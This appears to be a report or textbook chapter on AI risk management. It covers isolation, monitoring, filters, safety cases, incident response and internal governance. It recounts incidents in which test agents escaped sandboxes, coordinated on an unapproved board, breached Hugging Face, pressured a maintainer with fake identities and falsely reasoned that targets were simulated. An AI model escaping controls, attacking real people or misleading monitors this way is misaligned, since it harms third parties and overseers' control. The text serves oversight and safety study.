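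If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the work automatically. OpenAI can also use a central system called Control Room to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. For frontier models, the output also stops if Control Room fails.

Isolation usually fails because of a wrong setting or a service that several environments share, as OpenAI learned from incidents in July and September. Isolation is also better at limiting what a model can do than what it can find out. When AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

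Strong isolation and monitoring can delay research and require more computing. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. In August, many other research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

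### Limits on internal deployment

When OpenAI's staff begin using a model for ordinary work, the model can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before allowing this use, the company tests whether the model gets around security restrictions. It also replays records of past work in Codex, its coding tool, to see how the model tends to behave. Staff who use Codex must normally turn on Auto-Review, which assesses potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user.

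A limited trial reduces the number of people, tasks and systems that a faulty model can affect. The trial can still fail if those few systems are important, or if it does not resemble later use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model behaved badly in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but together led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI wrote new tests based on these failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it.

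OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging, but the replay mostly tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure that had prompted them. A different kind of failure could still get through, so OpenAI was sensible to restore only limited access.

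### Filters, access rules and human review

Input and output filters act on individual messages. OpenAI applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons to its staff as to the public. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* says that the institute tests such safeguards as well as models' capabilities, and that it expects safeguards to become more important as models improve.

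Filters can miss dangerous messages, especially when attackers adapt to them. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that works across many different requests. Filters can also block harmless messages. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter filter may miss fewer dangerous requests but will usually block more legitimate work.

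Access rules limit who may use a model. OpenAI restricts some of its models' strongest abilities to vetted users, through a programme for cyber defenders called Daybreak and one for life scientists called Rosalind. A vetted security researcher can then do work that a filter might block for everyone else. These rules fail if the company approves the wrong person, if someone steals an approved account, or if people can get the same ability elsewhere.

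The last problem may be the hardest. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Restricting access may therefore keep an ability from attackers for only a few months, although defenders can use that time to fix flaws. AISI has also tested whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. To the extent they can, restricting the original tools offers less protection.

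Human reviewers check individual decisions and may know something about the situation that isn't available to a filter. But their time is limited, and in the example above only about 1 in 106 flagged requests is dangerous. A reviewer who has just cleared a hundred harmless requests may clear the next one too quickly, just as the hospital's doctors may stop checking summaries that are nearly always right.

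Reviewers therefore need a default for when they are unsure, and pausing the model is a good one. In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, the most serious alerts go to the company's safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the model's work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

A reviewer also needs a way to stop the model. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility and human oversight separately among its ten principles for managing AI agents. An organisation can easily have one without the other. For example, a night-shift employee may see that an agent is deleting files but not have permission to stop it.

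After release, OpenAI also uses people and AI agents to investigate suspicious users. These investigators can connect activity across several accounts, which a filter that checks one message at a time cannot do. By then, however, the harm may already have happened.

### Security for model weights

Most of these safeguards work only while the model runs on computers that the developer controls. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters, access rules and reviewers, and can fine-tune it to remove much of its trained behaviour. Securing the weights therefore protects the other safeguards too, and developers need to do it from the start of training.

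The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief* that many security practices for conventional software are just as fundamental for frontier AI, but that developers must add practices designed for frontier AI. Access control and physical security, for example, still help prevent theft of a model's weights. But a competitor may also try to copy a model's abilities without access to the weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI looks for distillation when it investigates users.

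### How much several layers reduce the risk

OpenAI calls its approach defence in depth, which means that if one layer fails, another should prevent or limit the harm. This helps less when the layers fail on the same cases.

Suppose a developer has three layers against dangerous requests: the model's trained refusals, an output filter and a human reviewer. The share of dangerous requests that gets past all three is:

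m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Here m₁ is the share that the first layer misses, m₂ is the share of those that the second layer also misses, and m₃ is the share of the remainder that the third layer misses. If each layer misses 10% and they fail independently, 0.1% gets through:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But requests that get past one layer may be harder for the others to catch. If each later layer misses half of what passed the one before, 2.5% gets through:

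0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

| Out of 1,000 dangerous requests | Independent layers | Each later layer misses half |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the first layer | 100 | 100 |
| Get past the second layer | 10 | 50 |
| Get past the third layer | 1 | 25 |

Testing each layer separately may not reveal this 25-fold difference. In the right-hand column, the second layer misses 50 of the 100 requests that the first layer missed. If it also misses 50 of the other 900, its overall miss rate is still 10%, the same as in the independent case.

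The developer should therefore run the same test requests through every layer, even after one has blocked them, and record which requests each layer misses. By the 3/n bound, the developer would need to test about 3,000 dangerous requests and have none get through to show that the rate is no more than 0.1%. That result would apply only to the kinds of attack in the test.

Safeguards built on similar models are especially likely to fail together. Models trained on similar data with similar methods tend to have the same gaps, so if one fails to flag a harmful request, another may fail to flag it too. Suppose the hospital uses a second copy of its model to check every summary. If the model misinterprets an unusual abbreviation in a summary, the copy will probably make the same mistake.

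Monitors can also fail together when they rely on the same evidence. If three monitors all read a model's written reasoning, none of them will catch a plan that the reasoning leaves out. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops, and that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards improve as its models do. That is probably necessary, because people cannot read everything that thousands of agents write, but it also makes shared blind spots more likely.

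A better arrangement combines safeguards of different kinds. A refund limit in ordinary code and a network block do not depend on how a model interprets a message. A doctor who reads the original notes has evidence that someone checking only the summary lacks. If a second layer targets what the first tends to miss, the two together can do better than they would if they failed independently.

### The safety case

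Some risk will remain, and whoever has the authority to accept it needs a reason to believe it is low enough. A safety case sets out that reason. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes one as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries.

A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. It differs from a file of test results because it must include that argument. It should also state the conditions under which it lapses, after which nobody may rely on it until someone has reviewed it. The hospital group could write a short safety case for its summary tool.

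| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Clinicians will act on no more than 20 serious errors a year in AI summaries |
| Argument | The group produces 200,000 summaries a year. If at most 0.1% contain a serious error and clinicians miss at most 10% of those, they will act on no more than 20 |
| Evidence on errors | Reviewers checked 3,000 summaries and found no serious errors |
| Evidence on checking | Clinicians caught all 30 errors that the group planted in test summaries |
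| Setting | Emergency departments; named versions of the model, prompt and workflow |
| Lapses if | The model, prompt or workflow changes; use exceeds 200,000 a year; staff use summaries for another purpose; or new evidence puts either rate above its limit |

Writing the case this way makes its weak points easier to find. Each test gives 95% confidence in its own result, so the group can be only about 90% confident that both limits hold. The clinicians may also have checked more carefully because they knew about the test. A critic can point to either problem and ask for more evidence, which would be harder if the case said only that the tool is "safe".

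Developers of frontier models also need other kinds of argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. In future, a developer might also rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

These arguments can fail for different reasons. An argument from inability may no longer hold when the model improves or gets a new tool. An argument from control depends on filters and isolation continuing to work, so a successful attack undermines it. An argument from trustworthiness depends on evidence about behaviour, which is hard to obtain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try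 to expose bad behaviour. It also explains the limits of each method.

Safety cases can be biased because the people who write them usually want to release the system, and may look harder for evidence that supports the claim than for evidence against it. A long and well-organised document can hide this bias, so someone outside the project should try to refute the case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments support independent reviewers, encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using the cases to check compliance with any future regulation.

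### Safety cases for training

Most safety cases concern a system that is ready for use. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI expects the guidelines to change as it learns more and is working on a framework to formalize them.

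OpenAI acknowledges that its documentation is not yet a safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new and complex behaviour. Following the guidelines is therefore better than having no written argument, but it does not prove that a training run meets the standards of those industries.

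Anthropic has put more emphasis on the argument. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's policy at the time called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues claim by claim, while OpenAI's November account shows outsiders more clearly which safeguards protect a model at each stage. A good safety case needs both a clear account of the safeguards and an argument that they are enough, since that argument depends on how good the safeguards are.

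OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no numerical threshold, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a model passes. The hospitals avoid this problem by including a specific number, 20, in their claim.

A safety case for training is also harder to write than one for an aircraft. Aviation engineers can examine a fixed design, but training changes the model, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. A developer can therefore limit each case to a small amount of further training and decide in advance which test results would stop the run. OpenAI was doing something similar in August, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards.

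## Monitoring, changes and incidents

The hospitals' safety case lapses if the model changes, if staff use the summaries for another purpose, or if new evidence shows that an error rate is above its limit. Any of these could happen a week after launch, and the hospitals will know only if someone is checking for them.

A system can become riskier even when nobody changes the model. Users find new uses for it, as when a ward manager starts using the summaries to decide which patients can go home. Attackers learn which prompts work and share them. Engineers add tools, so an assistant that could once only give a customer bad advice can now also cancel an order. Customers may also allow the system more computing than the testers did, which may make it more capable than the system that was tested. AISI found that agents could solve harder tasks when it raised their computing limit.

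Developers also replace models, and the replacement may behave worse in some respects. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on.)

### What to monitor, and who does it

| What to monitor | Example | Who looks at it |
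|---|---|---|
| Reports of misuse or harm | A nurse reports that a colleague asked for a summary of a neighbour's record | A named person who can declare an incident |
| Error rates | Reviewers compare a random sample of summaries with the original notes each month | Clinicians from outside the project |
| Safeguard performance | The hospitals plant known errors and count how many clinicians catch | People who did not design the safeguard |
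| Agents' actions | The shop logs every refund, file change and network connection an agent makes | Software that can block an action, then security staff |

A deployer such as a hospital can see errors in its own summaries, while the developer may notice the same attack in many customers' accounts. OpenAI expects to learn of incidents from automated monitoring, its staff, support tickets and reporting forms, regulators, the press, and its own reviews of activity on and off its platform. Using several sources helps because automated monitoring detects only the patterns its designers thought of, and a customer who notices something strange can't tell whether others have seen it too.

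Reviewers who check small samples are slow to detect a change in the error rate. Suppose they check 500 summaries a month and the true rate of serious errors is 0.1%, the limit in the safety case. They will find three or more errors in only about 1.4% of months, or about once in six years, so three errors is a reasonable level for an alarm. If an update raises the rate to 1%, the first month's sample has an 88% chance of setting off the alarm. But if the rate rises to 0.5%, the chance is only 46% a month, and there is a 16% chance of no alarm in three months. In those three months, clinicians who miss 10% of errors would have acted on about 25 serious errors, more than the hospitals' tolerance for a year. The hospitals should therefore check many more summaries just after an update, when a change is most likely.

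According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI aims to generate an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour by its models. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a harmful action could continue for an hour. That may be quick enough to interrupt a slow intrusion, but not to stop an agent from deleting a database. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough. If an action can't be undone, software should block it or a person should approve it first.

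A model's visible reasoning is useful evidence for monitoring, but it is becoming less reliable. In May 2026, AISI published a report on how advances in AI could weaken oversight.

### Monitoring and privacy

Monitoring requires records of what people typed and what the system did, and these can be very sensitive. The hospitals' logs, for example, contain medical histories. A complete log makes misuse easier to investigate, but it also exposes more data if someone steals it. Staff who know that a manager may read every prompt might stop reporting their own mistakes, or move to a tool that nobody monitors.

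One compromise is to have software scan everything and let people read only what it flags, with a record of who read what. The hospitals can also count errors without keeping patients' names in the count.

Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. One happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. If the company had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it might never have known. Test transcripts usually reveal little about customers, so a developer can keep them for a long time with little risk to privacy. For customers' conversations, it is more reasonable to delete most of them early and keep the flagged ones longer, though some slow or well-hidden misuse will then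 escape investigation.

### Which changes need a new assessment

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI may run a "light-touch" evaluation when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a released model's risks have materially changed. The result helps OpenAI decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new version of the Model Report, which records the model's risk assessment.

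For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to completing a risk assessment and updating the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risk. Its three examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or connections to other systems that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident.

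OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

The exception for unchanged capabilities is too broad. Even if a model's capabilities have not changed in six months, attackers may have found better jailbreaks and customers may have connected it to their bank accounts. OpenAI's other triggers should catch sudden changes of this kind, but a scheduled review is most useful for gradual changes that set off no trigger. The exception for an upcoming release makes sense if the new model replaces the old one within the month, but release dates slip and customers may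 keep using the old model.

When OpenAI accepts a risk, it also records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for doing so. Any organisation, including the hospitals and the shop, could do the same, because staff can check a specific condition more easily than they can judge whether something has "materially" changed.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The same model moves to new chips or serving software | Light test: run a fixed set of cases several times, and do more only if the results shift |
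| The shop edits a policy document that the assistant reads | Light test, with extra cases on the edited policy |
| Someone updates or fine-tunes the model, or edits the prompt to fix a fault | Run the whole evaluation again and update the risk estimates |
| The system gets a new tool, permission, data source or group of users | Full reassessment, starting with what could go wrong |
| A serious incident occurs, or a condition in the safety case no longer holds | Full reassessment, with the affected use suspended |

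These rules are stricter than OpenAI's for an updated model. A developer that updates its models often can reasonably begin with a light test, but the experiments on emergent misalignment are a reason for that test to cover subjects the update was not supposed to affect. The hospitals should also run their fixed set of cases every week, since a supplier may change a model without announcing it.

If an update makes a system worse and the previous version was acceptable, the organisation should roll back first and look for the cause afterwards. Rolling back doesn't help when both versions have the same weakness, such as a jailbreak that works on each. In that case, the organisation has to remove a tool, restrict who can use the system, or withdraw it.

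It is best to write the rules for rollback and withdrawal before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep a popular product running. The hospitals might roll back an update if the first sample after it contains three serious errors, and withdraw the tool if the old version fails the same check. OpenAI's framework does not set conditions for withdrawing a model already in use. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model, because other people have copies.

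### From detection to repair

Suppose a customer emails the shop. Its assistant told her that her cracked kettle was safe to use, and she got an electric shock.

The employee who reads the email needs to recognise it as an incident, not just a complaint. Someone then triages it by rating its severity and telling the people who need to know. This case gets the highest rating because the customer was hurt and others may have received the same advice.

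The shop then contains the problem, even before it understands the cause, by sending safety questions to staff instead of the assistant. It also saves the conversation, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the exact model version, because a later update might make the answer impossible to reproduce.

Next, the shop has to find out how many other customers are at risk. A search for "cracked kettle" would miss a customer who wrote that the base had split. Anthropic had a similar problem on a much larger scale. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. While gathering material for METR, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude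 review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious. The first search was quick and allowed early disclosure, but it relied on Anthropic correctly identifying which tests might have had internet access.

The shop traces the answer back to find its root cause. Its software had retrieved a guide to returning teapots, which described small cracks as cosmetic. The model applied this guidance to an electric kettle, the output filter did not flag the answer as dangerous, and no test had covered product safety. If the investigation had stopped at "the model made a mistake", the shop would not have known what to fix.

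The shop can now correct the guide, use ordinary code to add a warning whenever a customer mentions a damaged electrical product, and test the assistant again before it answers safety questions. It should already have warned customers who received similar advice. It also tells the model's supplier and checks whether it must report the incident to an authority, and by when.

OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan follows much the same order. Response teams investigate the root cause, scope and impact, contain the harm, and then work on longer-term solutions. OpenAI may hold a retrospective "if needed" to record what it learned. An organisation should always hold one after a serious incident, because people quickly forget what they knew at the time and what they learned only later.

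### How this differs from fixing a software vulnerability

The steps for responding to incidents come from cybersecurity, and most of them also apply to generative AI. Teams running either generative AI or conventional software need someone on call, a severity scale, saved logs and a way to reach the people affected. The two differ in what each step can achieve.

| Step | Software vulnerability | Generative AI incident |
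|---|---|---|
| Confirm it | The same input usually reproduces the flaw | The team repeats the input many times and records how often the system fails |
| Contain it | Disable the feature or block the attack | Restrict tools, users or topics; blocking one wording achieves little |
| Find the cause | Engineers can usually locate the faulty code | The training, prompt, data, tools and test design may all contribute |
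| Repair it | Patch the code and run the tests again | Change the model or the limits around it, and assume that some of the fault remains |
| Disclose it | The vendor often publishes details once a patch is ready | There may never be a complete fix to wait for |

Disclosure is the hardest step to adapt from conventional software. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the vendor privately and gives it time to write a patch before publishing. In 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. A private reporting channel is just as useful for jailbreaks. But a developer may only be able to make a jailbreak less reliable, so a researcher who waits for a full fix may never publish. The same prompt may also work on other companies' models. The researcher could instead agree on a publication date with the developer, warn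 other developers privately, and publish the type of weakness without the working prompt.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents in the tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that the agents reached Hugging Face's production database while looking for a solution to the test problem. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

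Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board and about 700 took part in the attack.

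Detection and triage were the weakest parts of the process. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI missed several chances to notice the activity. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. Agents in separate sandboxes should not have been able to communicate, but this may have looked like a curiosity because no outsider had complained and the company was running a very large number of tests. If OpenAI had treated any unexpected contact between agents as an incident, it might have found the problem weeks before the attack. Its security team did discover the unusual activity in July, and Hugging Face's security staff and software agents also detected the intrusion.

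OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and repair. About a week later, Hugging Face published a post-mortem and OpenAI added seven points to its first account, as Fortune (2026) describes. The incident was larger than OpenAI had first reported, as the agents had also accessed customers' environments on other AI infrastructure services, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). OpenAI was still right to publish early, because the other organisations could start checking their systems sooner, but a first account should make clear that more affected organisations may be found.

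To contain the problem, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then restored more limited code execution and assessed each piece of work before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This was slow, but restarting everything at once would have relied on OpenAI having found every weakness.

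OpenAI also plans regular automated security tests and a more centralised incident response process. Centralisation addresses the missed warning in May fairly directly. A central team that receives everyone's reports is more likely to notice a pattern than a research team that sees one odd message and may move on.

### Agents that acted against real people in AISI's tests

AISI's incident happened later the same month, between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most that the models could do. No agent escaped from a sandbox in this case.

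AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

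In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to people, and one left messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. Some of those agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

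On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began checking within minutes, and within about an hour AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities the same day. Staff then reviewed every run with automated scans and expert reading. Much of the activity had taken place on GitHub. Before publishing its account on 4 August, AISI told GitHub about the incident and worked with it to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted.

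The activity was contained quickly once the alarm went off, but it had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to track the evaluation in real time. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. A scheduled review should catch this kind of gradual change.

The investigation found other contributing causes. Nobody had told the agents to limit what they did online or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the task. But agents acted the same way in other runs where they had what they needed to solve it as intended, so the mistake does not explain all of the behavior.

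AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them:

- **Internet access.** Staff must now justify giving an agent access to the internet, where it had been standard in this kind of test. AISI is also building finer network controls, so that an agent can reach what the task requires and little else.
- **Monitoring.** AISI introduced monitoring in real time that can flag or block actions outside the task.
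- **Evaluation design.** Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its task and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended solution works.

On 1 October AISI announced it had made the changes and could resume most evaluations, though some security work remained. Anthropic also restarted in stages after its own incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had resumed most reinforcement learning by 1 September but kept some high-risk environments closed until staff could review them or improve the monitoring tools.

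AISI continued to study why the agents had acted as they did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

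These findings make it harder to dismiss a model's bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model wrote that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, since a monitor that accepts the model's explanation may let a real attack continue. Network limits avoid this problem, and AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

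## Internal governance: who decides, who challenges, who checks

AISI accepted the risk of open internet access while its models were weaker, then took too long to revisit the decision as the models improved. To avoid this, an organisation needs someone who owns each risk, someone who questions the owner's judgement, and someone who checks that both are doing their jobs. Many large companies divide this work into three lines.

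### The three lines model

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts the Institute of Internal Auditors' version of the model to companies that develop and deploy AI.

The first line is the people who build or run a system. They own its risks, so they have to find, estimate and reduce them. For the hospitals' summary tool, they are the medical director and the project team, who know the tool best but also want to launch it.

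The second line is a separate risk function, usually with legal and compliance staff. Its members write the rules, help the first line follow them and challenge the results. If the project team tested the tool only on short records, the risk staff should ask about long ones.

The third line is internal audit. The auditors check whether the first two lines work effectively and report to the board of directors. Schuett describes their job as supervising the supervisors. The auditors have to be independent of management, which includes the first two lines.

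Nobody knows exactly where the three lines of defence model came from, but banking regulators were recommending something similar by 1999, and it spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that big technology companies or smaller AI laboratories had adopted it. The big companies did have risk teams, but these mostly dealt with lawsuits and reputation rather than harm to society.

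One reason to adopt the model is that it can expose risks that nobody is managing. Two teams may each assume that the other is handling a risk, or the person responsible may lack the time or knowledge to handle it. OpenAI's missed warning in May, when a team saw an agent using a message board, may have been a gap of this kind. Having two teams do the same work wastes money but is much less dangerous, and for catastrophic risks Schuett prefers too much coverage to too little.

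There is little evidence that the model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. But perceived risk can fall when actual risk doesn't, and the audited units may have had more room to improve. Banks that used the model have also had serious scandals, though they may have used it badly.

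Some critics think the three lines model creates a false sense of security. Schuett quotes two of them: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Others have proposed adding a fourth line of regulators and outside auditors, or even a fifth. More lines seem more likely to make responsibility less clear than to clarify it. Deciding exactly what each person in the organisation may do can help more.

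### Roles and powers

The three lines model separates building, challenging and auditing, but it does not settle who can stop a release. The hospital group could divide the powers like this:

| Role | Main duty | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner (the medical director) | Keeps the risk within the tolerance and supplies the evidence | Can withdraw the tool, or accept a risk within the tolerance if nobody objects |
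| Chief risk officer | Leads the second line, sets the rules for testing and challenges the evidence | Can hold a release for ten working days while the risk committee considers it |
| Risk committee | A group of executives who settle disputes | Can approve, restrict or reject a release, but not raise the tolerance |
| Internal auditor | Checks whether everyone else's work is effective | None, but can go straight to the board |
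| Board committee | Directors from outside management who set the tolerance and oversee the executives | Can stop any release or raise the tolerance |
| Outside assessor | Tests the tool or reviews the process | None, unless a contract or the law provides it |
| Protected channel for staff | Lets staff take concerns to the internal auditor without telling their manager | None, but the auditor must look into every report |

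Each risk should have one owner. Schuett advises against splitting final responsibility between several executives because each may then feel less responsible. He suggests that at a small research laboratory, the researcher in charge of a project should manage its risks day to day, under an executive responsible for all of them.

The chief risk officer works for management but should also report directly to the board. Otherwise a chief executive who dislikes a warning can keep it from the directors. Second-line staff often track figures such as the number of risks identified or the percentage of staff trained. These figures are easy to misread. For example, the number of identified risks may rise because the system has become more dangerous or because people have started looking for them properly.

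Schuett would generally not give a developer's safety researchers the second-line role, warning that they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. Researchers who built a safeguard also own the risk that it fails, so they should not be the only people who judge whether it is good enough.

The internal auditor has no power over releases because an auditor who approved a release would later have to audit their own decision. An auditor may check compliance with a rule, look for risks that everyone has missed, or test the model. Schuett also suggests looking for ways around a policy. For instance, if the hospital requires a full evaluation of each "new version", an auditor should check whether teams have started calling new versions "adjustments".

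Auditing conventional software often means checking records of who requested a change, who approved it and which tests passed. A generative AI system's records can be perfect even when the test itself was bad, so the auditor should also read and rescore some of the outputs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) identifies four matters to settle beforehand: what the auditors examine beyond the model, how much technical information they can see, whether they come from inside or outside the company, and how often they audit. Frequent audits stay relevant but slow the work down.

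Directors on a board committee usually work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. Internal auditors give them a second source of information. However, Schuett warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that senior managers can capture internal audit. The board committee should therefore appoint the head of audit, set that person's pay and meet the auditors without executives present.

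An outside assessor is harder for managers to influence but may know less. Schuett notes that companies may not want to share sensitive research with outsiders, and that an external audit usually covers only one point in time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators should see much more than an ordinary assessor, but they depend on the company to maintain their access.

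Protected reporting channels matter because the person who notices a problem is often junior. Anthropic prohibits retaliation for reports that it has broken its own scaling policy, and in 2026 it added a way for staff to make informal inquiries. This is useful because an employee who sees something odd is often unsure whether it breaks a rule and may not want to accuse anyone.

### A disputed release, step by step

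Suppose the supplier of the hospitals' summary tool replaces the model. The new version is faster and handles longer records, and the medical director wants it in use before winter. The group still tolerates up to 20 serious errors a year that clinicians act on and produces 200,000 summaries a year, and its clinicians still miss at most 10% of serious errors.

**The project team supplies the evidence.** Reviewers check 3,000 summaries from the new version and find two serious errors. The team calculates that clinicians would act on about 13 errors a year, which is within the tolerance:

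200,000 × 2/3,000 × 0.10 ≈ 13

The team sends the risk function this estimate, the exact model and prompt versions, the two faulty summaries and the scores for all 3,000.

**The chief risk officer objects.** Two errors in 3,000 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.21%, the 95% upper bound. At that rate, clinicians would act on 42 errors a year:

200,000 × 0.0021 × 0.10 = 42

The group's rules require the upper bound, not the measured rate. The chief risk officer puts the release on hold, and the old version stays in use.

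The medical director replies in writing that waiting has risks too. The old version sometimes leaves out the end of a long record, and doctors who don't trust that version write their own summaries, which also contain errors. These are good arguments for the new version, but they don't show that it is within the tolerance.

**The risk committee considers three options.** It could reject the release. It could ask for a new test on 6,300 summaries, where finding no more than two serious errors would bring the upper bound on the serious error rate down to 0.1%. But if the true rate is the one the team measured, the new version has only about a one in five chance of passing. Or the committee could limit the new version to 95,000 summaries a year, which would keep the number of errors at 20 even at the upper bound.

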